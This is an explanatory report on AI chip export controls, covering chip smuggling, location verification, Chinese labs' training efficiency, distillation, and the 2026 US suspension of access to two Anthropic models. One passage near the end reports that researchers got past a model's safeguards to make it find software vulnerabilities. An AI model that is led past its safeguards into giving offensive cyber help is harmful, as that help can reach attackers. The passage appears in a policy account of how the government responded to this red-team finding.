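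Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that customers often kept servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. But he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

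The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police.
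- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By November 17, 2026, the departments had announced no charges.

On November 23 BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can make that judgment without showing that any chip reached China. One of the seven is a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

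Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its processors. Comparing that inventory with Nvidia's sales records would settle much of the question of whether chips were diverted.

Huang has become more cautious in denying that Megaspeed diverted chips. In a written statement for a House interview on December 1, he denied it "to the best of my knowledge". Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, prepared for the Senate two days later, wrote only, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a finding that Megaspeed did divert chips would not necessarily contradict the newer wording.

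### Why diversion is hard to catch

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell servers to cloud companies, which may sell them again. Each seller knows its own buyer but has to take later buyers on trust, much as TSMC did when it made dies for Huawei's front companies. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the Senate hearing he conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China and blamed "sources of leakages" along a vast supply chain, according to *I need to be more careful* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

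Megaspeed was an Nvidia cloud partner, so a long supply chain does not fully explain its case. Huang testified that he learned of the federal investigation "sometime in 2024", at least five months before Nvidia stopped the sales. He also had an undisclosed personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board could not manage this conflict of interest because it did not know about it.

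Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, a smuggler who loses a third of the goods still breaks even, so occasional seizures are unlikely to end the trade. The prison sentence of up to 20 years for conspiring to violate export law is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

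Inspections abroad require agents, travel money and the host government's consent, and BIS must spread its staff and budget across every kind of controlled export. If Megaspeed's 136,000 processors all sat in eight-chip servers, a full count would mean checking 17,000 machines. Inspectors could check far fewer if they picked serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those servers running. If 50,000 of the processors were missing, the chance that ten servers picked this way would all be present is about 0.63¹⁰, or 1%. The method fails if the operator chooses what to show or has time to prepare, so surprise and access matter more than the number of inspectors.

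BIS also had few chances to stop a sale in advance. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a license until BIS's November 2026 rule took effect.

Policy caused some of the delay. The US blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months after its inspection, and Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of ignoring repeated warnings in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a Reuters report that the administration held off blacklisting more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and CXMT, to avoid friction with Beijing. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025.

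The departments reply that under President Trump prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that penalties in export cases have risen eighteenfold. Those figures don't measure how much smuggling goes undetected.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, and BIS disagree about how far the Megaspeed listing reaches. McGuire noted that BIS left out the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS answered that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

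### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A chip that could prove where it is would make many inspections unnecessary. One proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *D* cannot exceed

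*D* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. Suppose a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 750 kilometers. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China.

A fast reply in this test proves that the chip is near, because an operator can slow a signal down but cannot speed it up. A slow reply may mean only that the network is congested. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight path, so the computer has to be fairly close to the chip to get a useful answer. The reply must be faster still when the chip is near the Chinese border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometers from China, so a reply from there would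 have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out.

The test also assumes that the secret key cannot leave the chip, because another device with the key could answer in the chip's place. Ansari argues that no one can make governance hardware completely tamper-proof, so it should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment is.

A chip that never responds to a location check may be running in China, or it may still be in a box in Malaysia waiting to be installed. Officials would need to set a deadline for switching chips on and send someone to visit the sites that missed it.

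### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as is practicable. The department could choose hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

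The act would therefore not necessarily introduce signal timing, and a department under pressure from industry could settle for audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator might know when to expect the auditors. The allegations about replica servers support that objection to some extent. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the act would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

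Like the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act is set to become part of the annual defense bill. Eastland reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed, agreed on December 3. As of early December, Congress had not passed the defense bill, and the White House could still press for changes.

Nvidia opposed mandatory location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told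 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The two positions are less contradictory than they sound. Chips are fairly easy to locate when the customer cooperates, but no one has yet found a way to locate them at scale when the customer is trying to hide them. The objection is a good reason to test a mechanism against determined cheating before relying on it, but a weak reason to go without one.

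On November 30 Nvidia announced that it will require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, and will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 processors so far, under 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. In the written Senate statement, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

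## Training models with less computing power

A lab can get more out of each chip by designing a model that needs less arithmetic, calculating with numbers stored in fewer bits, and keeping chips busy when they would otherwise sit idle until data arrives. DeepSeek documented all three methods in detail for its V3 model, released in December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

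### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a license until late 2023. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released the following year.

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), so it does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model. However, a few experts, or subnetworks, can receive most of the tokens, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips wait. Earlier developers usually penalized the model for uneven use, which can make it worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable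 bonus to each expert's score when assigning tokens. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

A model also compares each token with earlier tokens in the text, an operation called attention. To do this, the chip keeps a record of every earlier token in memory. V3 compresses these records, which mainly helps when the model is answering users and memory is scarce.

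DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and an H800 multiplies them twice as fast, a gain that BIS's performance score does not reflect. But an 8-bit format has so few possible values that one unusually large number in a group makes the chip round the small ones crudely, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups. It also found that the H800 loses precision while adding up 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. It fixed this by moving the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 steps. In trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

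The last problem was communication between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and without special scheduling the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that each chip computed on one batch while data for another was in transit, which avoided nearly all the delay. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

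The network between servers moves about 50 gigabytes a second, while the H800's links inside a server move about 160 in one direction, or 3.2 times as much. A token can therefore be sent to about 3.2 experts on each of four servers, or about 13 in all, before the links inside the servers become the bottleneck. V3 uses eight, so the links that Nvidia slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule had capacity to spare, at least for this model. The network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed, was the tighter limit.

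### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.576 million for training V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The main run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000.

The $5.6 million total for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek points out, as well as salaries and the purchase of the cluster. If an H800 cost as much as an H100 did at its release, the cluster's 2,048 chips cost about $70 million before servers and networks. The total also excludes the cost of training the R1-series reasoning model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the run with a known method, but a lab that had to work out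 the method first would spend far more.

### What Chinese labs changed by 2026

Since V3, much of the saving has come from changes to attention, the step in which a model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of *n* tokens requires about *n*² ÷ 2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Three technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) from the Beijing developer Zhipu, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), describe different ways to avoid this.

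| Model | Weights, total and active | Change to attention | Saving the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | Merges the records of neighboring tokens and compares each new token with a selection of them | 73% less arithmetic per token and 90% less memory for the records than DeepSeek-V3.2, on a text of a million tokens |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion, 40 billion | Compares each token only with the earlier tokens that matter most | 1.5 to 2 times less attention arithmetic on long texts |
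| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | Replaces the records with a summary of fixed size in most layers | About 2.5 times the overall efficiency of Kimi K2, including gains from sparser experts and better data |

These savings can't be compared because they measure different things. DeepSeek's saving applies to running the model on very long texts, and Zhipu's covers only the attention part of the computation. Moonshot's is the broadest, since it describes how well the company turns computing power into a better model, but it is also the hardest to check.

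Attention methods that use less computing power can make a model worse. Zhipu tested several on a smaller model, using a benchmark that measures how well a model finds information in a text of 128,000 tokens. Limiting every other layer to recent tokens lowered the score from 75 to 45. The best alternative reached 70. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Zhipu then adopted for GLM-5, lost only 0.35 points in a separate test.

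Labs have also moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of 70 H100s. At 4 bits they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on 18. DeepSeek notes that current chips do not run its 4-bit weights any faster than 8-bit ones, so for now the benefit is lower memory use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on China in written testimony that Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models especially hard (Chan 2026). He added that some research has found a loss of quality at very low precision.

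The hardware behind these models is mixed. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on servers in Thailand. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on seven makes of Chinese chip. DeepSeek tested its new program for V4's expert layers on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on a Huawei Ascend SuperPOD, so Chinese hardware can handle at least that stage for a large model.

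Switching chips means redoing some of the engineering. Zhipu found that V3's attention settings, which DeepSeek had chosen to suit the H800, were inappropriate for other chips, and it changed them to reduce the computation needed to generate answers.

DeepSeek has also calculated how fast the links between chips need to be. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte a second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and faster links bring little benefit. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would need a link speed of about 163 gigabytes a second. Huawei advertises roughly six times that speed. An ordinary network between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second, would be too slow, which is a reason to run such models on large linked systems.

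Labs have spent much of the saving on larger models. By a common rule of thumb, the main training run takes about six operations per active weight per token:

- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

V4-Pro's main run was therefore about three times the size of V3's. It was still about a fiftieth of the Grok 4 total, although that total also includes post-training.

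Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency largely to necessity, citing a lack of money as well as chip controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted toward compression, cheaper fine-tuning and more efficient ways of running models. The timing is consistent with the controls causing the shift, but they may explain only part of it, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and gave researchers everywhere new reasons to make language models cheaper.

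### Training on a stronger model's answers

A lab can also save computing power through distillation. It sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab's model then learns from worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. To collect the answers, the lab needs only an account with the stronger model's provider.

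Labs routinely distill their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them all. American companies object to others distilling their models without permission. Chan reports that Anthropic has described large-scale distillation campaigns and attributed them to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. American labs now share information to stop these campaigns.

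Chan agrees that the campaigns are serious, but argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations. The published methods support the second point, since sparse attention reduces the arithmetic a model needs regardless of its training data. But they provide little evidence of how much of a model's final ability came from distillation, and a lab that had used it on a large scale would have good reason not to disclose it.

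Distillation also makes cost comparisons misleading, because the follower learns from a model that the leader has already paid to develop. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, but it works only while someone else has a stronger model.

### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

A lab's effective compute is

*E* = *C* × *e*

where *C* is the computing power of its chips and *e* is the progress it gets from each unit of computing power. If 1 stands for the leader and 2 for the follower, the leader's advantage is

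*E*₁ ÷ *E*₂ = (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂) × (*e*₁ ÷ *e*₂)

If the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and both labs are equally efficient, the leader's advantage in effective computing power is tenfold. If the follower then becomes 2.5 times as efficient, as Moonshot reports for K3, the advantage falls to fourfold. It returns to tenfold once the leader adopts the same methods.

Leading labs can easily adopt these methods for training with less computing power, because Chinese labs publish so much. Moonshot has released the code for K3's main engineering advances, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Copying a method can also take much less computing power than inventing it. Zhipu used 20 billion tokens of extra training to convert GLM-5 to sparse attention, about 2% of what DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

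Leading AI developers now share less about their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chinese labs train models more efficiently than American ones or are only more open about their methods.

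Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model, for the leader as well as for followers. A follower reaches the leader's old capability sooner, but by then the leader usually has a better model.

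The size of the resulting lag depends on how fast the follower's effective compute grows. If it multiplies by *G* each year and the leader has *R* times as much today, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *G* years

Take *R* = 10, and let efficiency grow 2.5 times a year, which is roughly Moonshot's gain between K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026:

- If the follower's computing power also grows fivefold a year, in line with the frontier trend, *G* is 12.5 and the lag is about 11 months.
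- If the follower's computing power does not grow at all, *G* is 2.5 and the lag is about 30 months. By then a leader on the frontier trend would have about 570 times the follower's computing power.

In this example, efficiency alone never closes the gap, because leaders gain twice as much each year from extra computing power as Moonshot gained from better methods. But a tenfold shortage of chips sets a follower back less than a year if it can keep adding chips at the leader's pace. The lag therefore depends on whether the controls slow the growth of the follower's chip supply. Distillation would shorten the lag in either case.

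The formula assumes that more computing power always makes a model more useful. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further gains hardly mattered. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, followers catch up. Every gain in efficiency therefore weakens a control meant to keep one particular capability from an army much more than it weakens a control meant to preserve a lead.

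### What else computing power buys

A lab uses computing power for much more than one training run, including for finding efficient methods. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, using about 1 trillion tokens, before using it for V3. Zhipu trained each of its alternatives to full attention on 190 billion tokens and then rejected them for GLM-5. A lab with more chips can try more ideas at once, so part of *e* depends on *C*.

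Labs also run models to prepare training data. Zhipu, for instance, used labels from language models to train a filter that picks useful web pages. Distilling from a lab's own models takes computing power too, because the lab has to run the teacher model to produce the outputs that the student model trains on.

V3's entire post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the total, but reinforcement learning can use far more. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing power goes to running the model, so more efficient attention helps here too. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model could practice tasks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* credits more efficient attention and faster programs with freeing the computing power for this. Zhipu used separate chips for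 generating attempts and for training on them, so that neither group has to wait for the other.

Running a model takes chips for as long as people use it. On its product site, Kimi (2026), Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips. K3 also activates more than twice as many weights per token as V4-Pro, which makes each answer more expensive to produce. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), DeepSeek priced R1 as a discount substitute for American models, but Moonshot did not do the same with K3. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

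## Late entrants other than China

The United States aimed its chip controls mainly at China, but they also affect countries whose companies buy or resell American chips. Since 2023, governments in the Gulf, Southeast Asia, India and Europe have faced license requirements, proposed caps and inspections. In June 2026, their citizens also lost access to two American AI models for more than two weeks.

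### Where the world's AI chips are

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, leaving about 10% for all other countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

Researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divide the world into a Compute North, whose countries host enough chips to develop AI; a Compute South, whose chips mostly run finished models; and a Compute Desert, which has no significant AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the census of AI chips in public clouds behind this division. A few countries host most of the advanced capacity. The census leaves out private clusters such as xAI's Colossus 2, so the real concentration is probably greater.

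Hosting large clusters also doesn't necessarily give a country control of them. In Malaysia, cloud companies and their tenants run the clusters. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the country's second finance minister, said that the large cloud companies there are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian government can inspect and tax these data centers, but it has no frontier developer of its own that could use them.

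### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS explained that Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The rule's exceptions divided the world into three tiers.

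| Tier | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France | No license for companies based there, if they certify that they will not pass chips on to others |
| Capped | Most of the world, including the Gulf states, India, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil | Licenses for large orders, up to a national cap |
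| Barred | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Licenses normally refused |

For ordinary buyers in each capped country, BIS set a combined limit of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A developer that somehow obtained every chip allowed under the cap could have repeated the Grok 4 training run in a little under seven months. BIS could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. Small buyers could each import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

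A company that passed a security review got a separate cap in each country, which rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set the caps to keep such companies about twelve months behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. The cap for the third quarter of 2026 was 220,000 H100s, a fifth of what Colossus 2 had that August. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so this cap amounts to a lag of a year or a little more, close to what BIS intended.

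BIS also limited where companies from the exempt tier could build under a single worldwide authorization. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the tier, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

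The rule also contained the first export control on the weights of AI models. Anyone who steals the file of weights can copy it and send it anywhere at once. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took five times as many. BIS exempted models whose developers publish the weights. It also placed no new limits on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Foreigners could therefore keep using the best American models, as long as the weights stayed in secure hands.

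### Why the rule never took effect

Companies did not have to follow most of the rule until May 15, 2025, which gave its opponents four months to contest it. Chipmakers and industry associations urged the new Trump administration to withdraw it as too broad and burdensome, according to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls on Advanced Chips and AI Models*. Partner governments protested too. The exempt tier included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so a French company could have bought chips that a Polish company would have needed a license for, although the two countries share a single market.

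Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Critics had also warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei could not meet demand at home, so this was not an immediate danger. But a country that expects a cap has reason to look for other suppliers early.

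According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies in other countries remained in place.

BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one license exception, for companies that make the chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, which it considers risky for reasons other than an arms embargo.

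### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in US country group D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology, so exporters have needed licenses to ship them advanced AI chips since late 2023. Washington used the licenses to draw the region away from Chinese technology. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

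President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week of May 2025 that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The UAE and the United States announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would operate. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and Humain ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

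The first approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft said that month it had sent the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE under earlier licenses and had permission to send 60,400 more.

Even the 35,000 GB300s approved have a TPP of about 2 billion if each counts as one B300. That is 2.5 times the old Diffusion Rule's limit for all ordinary buyers in a country through 2027. In 8-bit arithmetic, they equal about 84,000 H100s, enough in principle to repeat the Grok 4 training run in four months.

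The agreements give the Gulf states chips but only partial control. G42 and Humain own their chips, and Washington would have trouble taking them back. But most of the computing power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus is for American companies, and BIS can refuse future licenses. The 2026 rule is stricter in one respect for the Gulf than for Southeast Asia. BIS exempted American-owned buyers from the new license requirement in the five countries it added, but not from the restored requirement in the Gulf. An American cloud company therefore needs a license to bring chips into Abu Dhabi, but only has to file a report to bring them into Johor.

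Supporters of the agreements argue that the Gulf has cheap energy and capital, and that refusing to sell would give Huawei a market. Opponents say chips could be diverted to China, and they object to putting some of the world's largest clusters under governments that Washington cannot fully oversee. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit addressed the objection about oversight. Without it, the size of the American presence in the Gulf depends on individual licenses, which an administration can grant in return for investment.

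### Malaysia and its neighbors

The license requirement of November 2026 also covers Southeast Asia's own AI projects. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule affects anyone who wants to own chips, including telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider face less disruption. A Malaysian university must therefore apply to BIS if it wants its own cluster, but not if it rents the same chips from Microsoft.

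Hendrichs expects delays of months for new projects. Uncertainty could do more damage than refusals in the short term, because lenders will not release money until they know when the chips will arrive. Malaysian companies have asked for clearer guidance on the licenses, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

The forecast effect on Malaysia's economy is small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption at data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Data centers and cloud projects matter more to investment. They made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. Neither figure measures the harm to a local AI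 project that cannot get chips.

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only about 1% of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. A company in Singapore can therefore buy chips that Singaporean officials never see, which makes the city useful to both honest regional headquarters and smugglers. Wong said the government tracks the chips that stay in Singapore and would help American officials check them. The same week, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work out arrangements for trusted users.

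Companies in the region also face pressure from Beijing. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote the analyst Greg Poling, who summarizes Washington's message as being that a company wanting the best American chips "can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is less strict than that, because a data center can still serve Chinese companies below a threshold or with a license. But in May 2025 China's Commerce Ministry warned that companies enforcing US restrictions on Huawei's chips could break its law against foreign sanctions. If Beijing applied that law to the new rule, a data center could be unable to obey both countries' laws.

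### India and Europe

India was in the capped tier in January 2025, but BIS left it off the list of five countries in November 2026. An Indian company can now generally import advanced AI chips without a license, as long as no controlled user is behind the purchase. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Hindustan Times that India's main obstacle is its power grid and physical capacity to host data centers. He added that if India becomes a global hub, Washington will want to make sure chips there do not train models for restricted Chinese companies. Malaysia attracted Chinese tenants as its data center industry grew, so similar growth could lead to the same license requirement for India.

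The end of the Diffusion Rule also removed the division among EU members. Since the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, European governments have worried more about losing access to AI models than about buying chips.

### The letter on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It explained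 later that month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the letter kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

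The letter had two legal bases, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license when an item might reach foreign military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown identifies several departures from past practice:

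- The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights.
- It treated using a model over a network as an export, contrary to BIS's advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014.
- It applied a provision written for particular countries, such as China and Russia, to every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations, and on June 30 he lifted the controls altogether after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. He said the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

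Businesses and governments in allied countries had lost access without warning or contractual remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski write. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The concern continued after the order ended. Later in 2026, Anthropic gave a new version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organizations first and did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test it before release, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it. OpenAI, however, gave the institute early access to its Astra model.

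### Four ways to get AI

A country without a frontier developer can combine several sources of AI, each with a different weakness.

| Source | What the country holds | What others can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| American chips with conditions | Chips on its own territory | The next purchase |
| Chinese chips | Chips on its own territory | Supply, which is already short |
| Open Chinese models | A permanent copy of the weights | Later versions, and chips to run them |
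| Paid access to American models | Nothing | The whole service, within hours |

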